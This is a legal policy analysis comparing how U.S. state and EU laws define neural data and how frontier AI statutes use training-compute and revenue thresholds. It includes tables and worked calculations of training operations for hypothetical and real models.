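The Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit that worked on the Colorado, California and Montana laws, gives the wording of the first four statutes in a briefing note, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*. Vermont's definition comes from its General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026).

| Law | Main wording | Data inferred from non-neural signals | Must the data serve to identify someone? |
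|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (in force August 2024) | "measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" | Not mentioned | Yes, on the usual reading |
| California (January 2025) | "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" | Excluded | No |
| Montana (October 2025) | "captured by neurotechnologies", or from measuring either system, or "associated with neural activity" | Excluded, with examples | No |
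| Connecticut (July 2026) | "measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" | Not mentioned | No |
| Vermont (January 2028) | Same as Connecticut | Not mentioned | No |

Delaware's amendment takes effect in January 2027 and adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *The Delaware Effect* (2026), describes the new category as "brain activity measurements". That suggests a definition like Connecticut's, although a client bulletin is weak evidence of what a court would count as neural data.

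Vermont passed a second law in 2026, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence*. It recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but does not define the phrase. The legislature removed enforceable privacy standards from the bill before passing it, according to *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley. A state advisory council has until January 15, 2027, to propose definitions.

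### Central system only, or both

Connecticut and Vermont protect only data from the central nervous system. Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, suggests that Connecticut's legislators probably considered data from the peripheral nervous system less sensitive. The limit makes Connecticut's law much narrower, and Victory expects it to cover little beyond EEG devices, brain-computer interfaces and similar tools.

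The word "central" can determine whether Vermont's act covers a small company. The act applies to a company that handles the personal data of 35,000 consumers or the sensitive data of 3,000. A start-up with 5,000 customers for its brain-reading headband must therefore comply with the whole act, while one with as many customers for a muscle-reading wristband may be exempt from most of it, provided it does not sell their data or handle another kind of sensitive data.

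The two systems are also hard to separate in practice, as Victory notes. Electrodes on the forehead pick up blinks and facial muscle tension along with brain activity, and engineers have to filter these out. If the filtering is imperfect, a focus score may partly reflect how much the wearer was frowning. A court would probably still treat the whole recording as neural data, because it would be strange to exempt a headband for measuring the brain inaccurately.

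Vermont's list of sensitive data includes "genetic or biometric data or information derived therefrom", but it lists "neural data" without mentioning derived information. A headband maker could argue that a focus score is only derived from neural data and so isn't covered, since the legislature expressly included derived information for genetic and biometric data. Clayton Zellmer made the same kind of argument about neighboring definitions in BIPA. The argument is weaker here because Vermont defines neural data to cover "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system, which fits a score computed from the measurement. Still, adding "or information derived therefrom" after "neural data" would have removed the doubt.

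### Inferences from non-neural signals

A law that protects data from both the central and peripheral nervous systems needs another limit, or it could cover nearly everything the body does. California excludes information "inferred from nonneural information" but does not define "nonneural". Montana more helpfully excludes information about "the downstream physical effects of neural activity" and gives pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples. Connecticut and Vermont need an exclusion less, because limiting their definitions to the central nervous system already removes most of these signals.

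California's law has a further limit outside the definition. According to *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025), the state's extra protections for sensitive information apply only when a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about a consumer. The headset that uses brain signals only to adjust its own volume records neural data, but its owner therefore gets no special right to limit the use of that data.

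Under the Delaware amendment, by contrast, inferences from ordinary data now count as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. The state's announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), describes this change as the most consequential part of the new definition.

Delaware's rule about inferences probably covers a mood inferred from someone's pulse only if the mood reveals something else on the state's list, such as a medical diagnosis. A rule of this kind works well for categories that describe people, such as pregnancy or immigration status, which a shopping history can reveal. It works badly for neural data, a category defined by where the data came from, because analyzing a pulse cannot reveal a brain recording that nobody made.

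### Use for identification

Colorado adds neural data to its privacy act as part of a wider category called "biological data". This category covers data from the technological processing of a person's biological, physiological or neural properties, among others, but only if somebody uses or intends to use the data "for identification purposes".

Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products, if any, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. A headband company already knows its customers from their accounts and reads their brain activity to report how well they concentrated. Colorado's legislature wrote into the law a stricter version of the identification requirement that Illinois judges have debated for biometric identifiers. That was a mistake for neural data, because the harm comes from what the recording reveals about a person whose name the company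 already has.

A regulator could also argue that the sentence adding neural data to the Colorado act's category brings in all neural data, because the act's separate definition of the term does not mention identification and requires only that a device can process the information. Mathews and Victory both read the identification limit as applying, and the grammar supports them, since "includes" most naturally introduces an example of what a definition already covers. But a court might hesitate to accept their reading because it leaves the country's first neural privacy law with very little to regulate.

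An Alabama bill from 2026 copies Colorado's two definitions almost word for word but avoids the problem by applying its restrictions to "biological or neural data", as Cooley's (2026) survey of that year's bills shows. The identification limit therefore affects only biological data.

### Montana's borrowed definition of "entities"

In 2025, Montana added neurotechnology data to its genetic privacy law. The law's duties apply to an "entity", defined as an organization that offers genetic testing directly to consumers or that "collects, uses, or analyzes genetic data". The amendment did not change this definition, so on a literal reading, a company that sells EEG headbands and never handles genetic data has no duties under the law.

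Victory thinks the legislature may have carried over the old definition by accident, and that this definition could greatly reduce the number of companies the law covers. Mathews reads the law as applying to any entity, however small, that handles Montana residents' neural data. On that reading, it is the strictest of the first four laws. A company must get separate consent for several uses, and express consent before it gives neural data to a customer's employer or life insurer.

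Victory's reading follows the statute's wording more closely, but Mathews's reading makes better sense of what the legislature was doing. The bill passed the Montana House 99–0 and the Senate 49–1, and lawmakers presumably meant it to apply to some companies, yet hardly any genetic testing company also sells brain sensors. However, a court that agreed with Mathews would have to add a whole class of companies to a definition that does not mention them, and a headband company would have a good argument that the statute gave it no fair warning.

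A short amendment would correct Montana's definition of "entity". Illinois Senate Bill 2994, introduced in early 2026, shares much of Montana's wording and would also place neural data in a genetic privacy law, but its definition of "entity" names organizations that offer neurotechnology to consumers or that collect, use or analyze neurotechnology data.

Montana's problem could easily recur, because most of these laws amend older statutes and are subject to their limits. A 2026 bill in Virginia would have made neural data a type of biometric data. Virginia's existing definition of biometric data covers only data "used to identify a specific individual", so companies could have argued that the limit that weakens Colorado's law also applied in Virginia.

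### Six devices under four statutes

The table shows how the first four statutes apply to six kinds of data in a case where the company can link the data to a named customer, nobody uses it to recognize people, and Montana's law is assumed to apply to the company despite the law's definition of "entity".

| Data | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus score from an EEG headband | Probably not (arguable) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
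| Muscle signals from a wristband | Probably not (arguable) | Probably (arguable) | Could go either way | Probably not (arguable) |
| Heart rate from a smartwatch | No | Probably not (arguable) | Probably not (arguable) | No |
| Pupil size from an eye tracker | No | Probably not (arguable) | No | No |
| Keystroke timing | No | Probably not (arguable) | No | No |
| Emotion inferred from a camera | No | No | No | No |

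An EEG headband that produces a focus score measures brain activity, so its raw signal counts as neural data everywhere except perhaps Colorado. The score is inferred from that signal. California excludes only inferences from *nonneural* information, which implies that it still protects inferences from neural recordings. In Colorado, coverage depends on whether the identification limit applies to neural data.

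The wristband is the hardest case because the electrical signal it records comes from muscle fibers, which are not part of the nervous system. But a fiber normally fires only when its nerve does, so the recording closely follows the nerve's activity. Lawyers already treat fNIRS as a measurement of the brain even though it measures blood, and by the same logic the wristband measures the peripheral nervous system. Its recordings should therefore qualify as neural data under California's law.

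In Montana, the company could argue that muscle signals are "motor activity", which the statute excludes. The state could respond that the exclusion covers downstream physical effects, such as the movement of a finger, and that a device built to read nerve commands is exactly what the legislature meant by neurotechnology. Both arguments are reasonable. Connecticut's statute probably doesn't cover the signals, because the nerves in the arm are outside the central nervous system. A lawyer could point out that the cells that drive these muscles begin in the spinal cord, which is part of the central system, but a court is unlikely to classify a wristband on that basis.

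**Heart rate.** A watch measures the heart, which has its own pacemaker but is sped up or slowed down by autonomic nerves in the peripheral nervous system. Victory thinks smartwatch use might technically count under some definitions, while Mathews treats heart rate as outside these laws. Mathews has the better view, particularly in California, where a conclusion about someone's nerves based on their pulse looks like an inference from nonneural information. Montana's list of examples omits heart rate, but the list is not exhaustive and includes breathing rate, which is very similar. Even so, Mathews advises companies to keep an inventory of muscle signals, and of heart rate variability when they use it to infer mental states.

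**Pupils and keystrokes.** Montana's exclusion names pupil dilation, and it covers typing because typing is plainly motor activity. California's answer is less certain only because its statute does not define "nonneural". Victory observes that typing involves signals from the brain through the nerves to the hands, and the statute's wording does not clearly rule out treating keystrokes as neural data for that reason. But a keyboard measures the movement of keys, and a judge would have little reason to call that a measurement of nerves.

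Software that infers emotion from camera images relies entirely on the face and does not measure the nervous system. None of the four statutes treats the result as neural data, even if the software is more accurate than the headband.

The Colorado column would change if the companies used their data to recognize people. Some banks check a customer's typing rhythm to detect impostors, and Colorado's broad definition of biological data might cover those typing records. The law could therefore protect a record of how someone types but not a brain recording that isn't used to recognize them.

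### Whether the source is the right test

Victory's main objection is that lawmakers want to protect thoughts and feelings, but a company can infer these from many kinds of data. Software that combines heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech patterns may reveal an emotional state at least as well as a brain sensor does. A browsing history can also give clues about what someone is thinking. If the aim is to protect emotional states, it makes little sense to do so only when the evidence comes from a brain sensor.

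The source test is also over-inclusive. Mathews notes that some devices collect data from the nervous system without deriving anything about the person's mind. The maker of a wristband used only to move a cursor, for example, may need the same consent as a company that sells profiles of people's attention.

Victory also argues that these laws encourage "neurohype", or exaggerated beliefs about what the technology can do. Cooley's survey calls neural data "direct and unfiltered insight" into a person's cognitive and emotional state. That poorly describes data from a headband with a few electrodes, because engineers have to filter the signal heavily before it is useful.

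The Neurorights Foundation defends the narrower definition and advises states to copy the one that the American Medical Association adopted in June 2025. That definition covers data from the central and peripheral nervous systems and excludes data inferred from nonneural information. The association opposes any broader definition because it considers data from other biosensors a separate category that needs its own regulation. The foundation adds that such data is "much less sensitive", but its note offers no evidence. Heart and breathing data can be very revealing.

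The foundation's other argument, a political one, is stronger. Legislators in all of the first four states considered protecting data collected by other biosensors and rejected the idea. Each kind of sensor has companies that would oppose the bill, so extending the definition to watches, cameras and keyboards would create more opponents with each device. This is a good reason for an advocate to accept a narrow law, but it does not show that a narrow law covers the right data.

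A better defense of the source test is that brain recordings may reveal more in the future than they do now. Mathews lists personality traits, willingness to take risks and memories of specific stimuli among the things companies could infer from neural data. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories people were listening to, after collecting about sixteen hours of training data from each person. A company that stores a recording today could analyze it again with better software in ten years. A law based on the company's purpose when it collected the data might miss this later analysis, because the company may not have planned it yet.

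The strength of this argument depends on the device. The Texas group used a large hospital-type scanner, and a consumer headband captures far less. The argument is strong for detailed recordings, such as those from implants, because they contain much more information than anyone can currently extract. Heart rate is a much simpler signal, so better software can extract only a limited amount from it.

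The argument justifies protecting brain recordings based on their source, but it does not justify leaving inferences about emotion from a pulse or a face unprotected. Protecting brain recordings and protecting inferences about emotion are different problems, and one definition can hardly solve both. Mathews expects later laws to move toward regulating worrying uses of cognitive and emotional data, regardless of which sensor collects it.

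Vermont's privacy act defines some of the data it protects by how a company uses it. Besides neural data, the act protects "consumer health data", which is any personal data that a company uses to identify a physical or mental health condition. If a watch company uses heart rate to detect depression, the definition covers that data even though no electrode was involved. It does not cover the same data when the company uses it to tell an advertiser that the wearer is bored, because boredom is not a health condition.

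### The MIND Act, UNESCO and Chile

The Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, a bill that three U.S. senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and "other related data." The bill defines neural data by source, as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system with neurotechnology. The second category covers physiological and behavioral signals that can reveal mental states, such as heart rate variability, eye movements and facial expressions, so the study would include data from smartwatches, eye trackers and cameras. A broad definition burdens companies much less in a study than in a law that requires consent, which may be why the sponsors chose one.

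UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, covers both neural data and non-neural data that allows inferences about mental states. The recommendation is not binding, so companies do not have to determine exactly which non-neural data it covers.

Chile's protection is binding but much less detailed. Mathews credits Chile with being the first country to recognize a right to neural privacy, through a constitutional amendment. The 2021 amendment protects brain activity and the information that comes from it, without naming any device or listing exclusions. In *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023), the Chilean Supreme Court applied it to a consumer EEG headset and ordered the manufacturer to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one. An EEG recording is information from the brain under any interpretation, so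 the court did not need a more precise definition. A muscle-reading wristband would be a harder case, because the command to move a finger starts in the brain but the device detects it in the arm.

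## Frontier models defined by training compute

Unlike neural data laws, which define what they cover by the source of a recording, most frontier AI laws define it by the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold, which is only an indirect measure of danger, is 10^26 operations in California, New York and Illinois, and 10^25 in the European Union.

### Why legislators count operations

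*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators turned to compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. First, a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Second, governments can restrict access to the chips through export controls and licenses. Third, anyone with the right records can count operations, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring capability.

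Developers can also estimate training compute early, because they have to plan a big run and allocate the chips for it in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total before the main run starts. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the frontier AI act usually known as SB 53, similarly directs a state department to favor simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

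A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute grows, and better prediction has generally come with better performance on tasks. But nobody has a formula for predicting, from the number of operations used in training, whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

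A large training run is easier to detect than to measure exactly. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. A run on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 700 watts each, would consume more than a hundred times as much. Infrared imaging can also detect the heat of an undeclared data center. But a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to evade detection. Ansari finds that every jurisdiction with a threshold relies on developers' self-reported figures and has no independent way to check them.

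### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer's original training run uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4% below a legal threshold of 10^26. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well. If this takes another 10%, the total comes to about 1.06 × 10^26, and the law covers the model only if it counts reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

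The developer could also estimate the total from its hardware. The European Commission gives a formula that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 25,000 of them perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations in about 90 days. But if they actually averaged 55% of peak speed, they performed nearly 1.06 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, and the model passed the threshold before any reinforcement learning.

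The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure if the developer documents its assumptions. For a figure of 9.6 × 10^25, that range is roughly 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. The American definitions don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error, so a developer this close to the threshold has to judge how much error is reasonable.

The short formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for any one token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct number to put in the formula is 37 billion, because unused parameters add no operations. The result is 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

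### The thresholds compared

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more computation than that, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

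President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its compute threshold. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a bulletin from the law firm McDermott, notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's. California had already used 10^26 in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the governor vetoed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the 2025 act as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally also included a cost test and a clause on distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed both and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

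| Instrument | Status | Number | What counts toward it | Modified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not specified | No separate rule |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | 10^26, plus a cost above $100 million | Not specified | A fine-tuned version of a covered model counts as a new one from 3 × 10^25, if the fine-tuning costs over $10 million |
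| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other "material modifications" | Added to the total |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill from July 2026 | 10^26 | Same, but with "substantial" in place of "material" | Added to the total |
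| EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 10^25, as a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | All computing meant to enhance capabilities before deployment | See the guidelines |
| Commission guidelines | Published July 2025, not binding | 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | Computing that directly updates the parameters | Whoever modifies a model becomes its provider above one third of the original compute |

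The EU has two training-compute thresholds, one for each tier of regulation, and only the higher one is in the AI Act itself. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, and those whose models also pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk.

Ansari reports that training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the EU's upper compute threshold and the American one represents only about twenty months of growth.

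The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, apparently without changing the 10^25 threshold. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and clarifications of scope. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26.

According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a bulletin from the law firm Crowell & Moring, a more recent federal executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold.

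### Which operations belong in the total

The precision of a threshold of 10^26 operations depends on a list of what to count. California's list is one sentence long, while the Commission's runs to more than a page. The Commission warns that methods change too quickly for any list to be complete.

The two approaches differ on synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all 100 to find the 10. SB 53 counts "computing for the original training run", and generating text beforehand is not obviously part of that run. A developer that uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations for a training run and another 5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data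 exceeds 10^26 under the Commission's method but probably not under SB 53.

The Commission leaves out several kinds of work that a developer might otherwise include:

- testing the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- failed experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned
- training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled
- training auxiliary models, such as the ones that score answers during reinforcement learning

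The last of these matters more as reinforcement learning grows. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which could easily include training the scoring model. It should also include generating the model's attempts, even those the developer discards. For the general-purpose tier, by contrast, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters. If a court read California's rule that way, the example model would pass 10^26 only if more than 4 × 10^24 of its 9.6 × 10^24 reinforcement learning operations went into updates. California's wording doesn't support such a narrow reading, but it doesn't expressly rule it out.

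"Material modifications" is also undefined. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, replaces it with "substantial modification" and defines that term, but in a way that makes the total harder to calculate. The definition covers significant changes in how a developer *deploys* a frontier model, such as releasing the weights (the model's parameters) or adding a feature. Releasing weights uses practically no computing, so it adds practically nothing to the total. The definition is also circular, since it applies only to frontier models and the total determines whether a model is one. The drafters seem to have written the term for the bill's reporting duties and then used it in the counting rule, where it does not fit. The bill directs a Commerce Department official to set criteria for the term within 180 days, and those criteria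 could fix the definition.

Models still in training raise a smaller problem, because the American definitions describe a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 avoids this problem by defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" that much compute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same words. The federal bill and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omit them. Under either of these texts, a developer halfway through a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The argument would probably fail, since both texts cover a developer who has "initiated" or "initiates" the training of a frontier model.

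### When another company modifies the model

Suppose the developer in the example skips reinforcement learning and releases its model after 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A second company downloads the model and trains it for another 6 × 10^24 operations. The resulting model took 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above the threshold, although neither company performed that many on its own.

Under SB 53 and the New York bill, the second company is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and that company used only 6 × 10^24 operations. The first company is not one either, because its own model stayed under the threshold. A frontier model can therefore exist without a frontier developer, in which case no one has the duties that fall on developers.

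Illinois and the federal bill tie the computing to the person less clearly, so a regulator could more easily argue that the second company is a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered. In New York, companies that only run or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

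Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Below that, the modified model was meant to be a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause catastrophic harm. But the bill mistakenly defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and *cost more than* $10 million. Read literally, this excludes all fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, including the kind that removes a model's safeguards, which can take very little computing. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to resolve the error.

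Under the EU's one-third rule, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission explains that the threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for those who modify large models. For the model in the example, the threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and the second company used far less.

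If the second company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a model above 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24. The second company has used 6 × 10^24, so it now counts as a provider with all the systemic-risk duties, which gives it a reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now, and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking". The threshold is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the actual test. A modification that removes safeguards might meet that test while using little compute, and a company that checked only compute would miss this.

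### What makes a model a "foundation model"

Under the state laws and the federal bill, a frontier model must both exceed 10^26 operations in training and be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a "broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". None of these texts explains the phrases, which closely follow a definition that the European Parliament proposed for the AI Act in 2023. The final Act replaced it with "general-purpose AI model".

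The extra condition in SB 53 excludes some large models that SB 1047 would have covered. SB 1047 applied to any AI model that passed its compute and cost tests, so the developer of an enormous weather model would have had to plan for a "full shutdown". SB 53 leaves out a weather model because it is not designed for general output. A large chatbot clearly meets all three conditions, as do most of the models that legislators had in mind.

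Specialized models are harder to classify. A developer might train a model on every known protein sequence. The data set would be huge but contain only one kind of data, and "broad" could refer to either size or variety. The model would output only proteins, though these might do almost anything in a cell. A court could reasonably decide that this is not a foundation model. Yet a biology model might provide expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is the first item in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

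Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by setting a lower threshold for biological data, and no state law has a similar provision. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is ten times the order's biological threshold but a hundredth of the states' general threshold, so the state laws would not cover ESM3 even if "broad data set" were perfectly clear.

The phrase "designed for" raises a different difficulty because it depends on what the developer intended. A company could train a very large model on software and security reports and claim that it designed the model only to find flaws in code. The law applies only if all three conditions hold, so showing that one of them fails is enough to avoid it. A regulator would have to judge the company's intent from its internal documents and advertising.

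The AI Act's definition is based on capability, requiring a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's compute threshold of 10^23 is a shortcut for applying that definition, and it covers only models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because several of the small models on which the lower figure was based came from academic and nonprofit groups, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

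Because the compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions, the guidelines include an exceptionally general model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations and exclude a model above that level that does only one thing. Their worked examples are the most helpful part. A model that transcribes speech is outside the definition even at 10^24 operations, because transcription is a narrow task. A song generator is also outside it, although its lyrics technically count as language. No American statute includes such examples. New York's regulator has wide authority to write rules and could publish some, which would help developers more than another attempt to define "broad".

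### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The debate over whether compute is a good proxy developed in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended it as the most suitable measure then available for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They also argued that a threshold should serve as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer has to take.

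Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two before, thanks to better data and training methods. The relationship between compute and risk therefore keeps changing, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other indicators to measure risk.

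Later evidence supports Hooker's view that the link is weak. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a further-trained version of V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Training V3 had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so one of the strongest models in the world was well below the EU's upper threshold and at about one-thirtieth of the American one. Models like o1 and R1 also depend heavily on extra computation during inference, which none of these thresholds include. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it is looking for alternatives.

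Ansari finds that every regime depends on self-reporting, so the outside verification of compute that Heim and Koessler say is possible does not yet happen in practice. Counters built into chips could change that, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely.

The case for compute is stronger against the alternatives. The Commission's own data shows why the most obvious one, the number of parameters, is a poor measure. One model on its list has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, because the developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, over six times as many, but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Ranking the models by size would put the second above the first because it ignores how long the developer trained each one.

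How well the compute proxy works depends largely on where dangerous abilities appear first. If they appear in the biggest training runs, a compute threshold gives regulators an early look at each one, even if smaller models catch up later. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. If that gap is typical, regulators get a short early look before the ability is available in models that the law does not cover. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

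Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against treating any model below the threshold as safe. It is weaker against using the threshold to decide who must publish a safety plan and report accidents, which is most of what SB 53 does. If a harmless model exceeds 10^26 operations, its developer has some extra paperwork. The threshold becomes harder to defend as legislatures add heavier duties. Illinois requires the largest developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The AI Act lets developers show that a model above the threshold is harmless, but Illinois's definition of a frontier model does not.

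### How many models the thresholds catch

In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring estimated that "only a handful" of models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At that rate, the number would nearly double every year after 2027.

The EU's upper threshold, 10^25, covers more models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified over 30 models above it by June 2025, and there must be more by now. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that, around the time the Commission's guidelines came out, Epoch had counted at least 201 models above the general-purpose threshold of 10^23, with another 126 possible. The three thresholds therefore differ greatly in how many models they cover.

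All of these figures are outsiders' estimates, and the laws will not necessarily make them more accurate. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. In the EU, a developer must report training compute to the European Commission to two significant digits, but the guidelines do not require the developer to publish the figure.

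There are fewer companies than models, because one company often trains several. The first official list of developers should come from New York. Cooley reports that the state's regulator must publish the names of developers that file the disclosure statements required from January 2027. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to file, so the list will not include a smaller company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

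## Frontier developers defined by revenue and spending

A compute threshold gives a start-up and a trillion-dollar company the same duties if they train models with the same number of operations. Most American frontier laws therefore add a second test based on the company's finances, and reserve the heavier duties for developers that meet it. In New York, every frontier developer must publish a short report for each new model it releases and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only a "large frontier developer" must also write and follow a safety framework, send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models, and file a statement of who owns it. California's rules on frameworks and release reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

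Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are. Suppose a safety framework costs $5 million a year in staff and testing. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 50% for one that earns $10 million. Exempting the smaller company spares it a heavy expense but does not make its model safer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued that small developers also pose less risk. When it endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that startups and smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models".

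### How the laws measure size

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at $500 million in gross revenue. California and New York count revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes the threshold partway through a year keeps its lighter duties until the following January.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, classed a developer as large once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's revenue test, so companies now check the same figure in both states. But the spending test was more closely tied to the risk, because it measured how much frontier training a company had done rather than its sales.

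In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which put most of its mandatory duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McGuireWoods, in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), expected the draft to affect relatively few companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, also required a company to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

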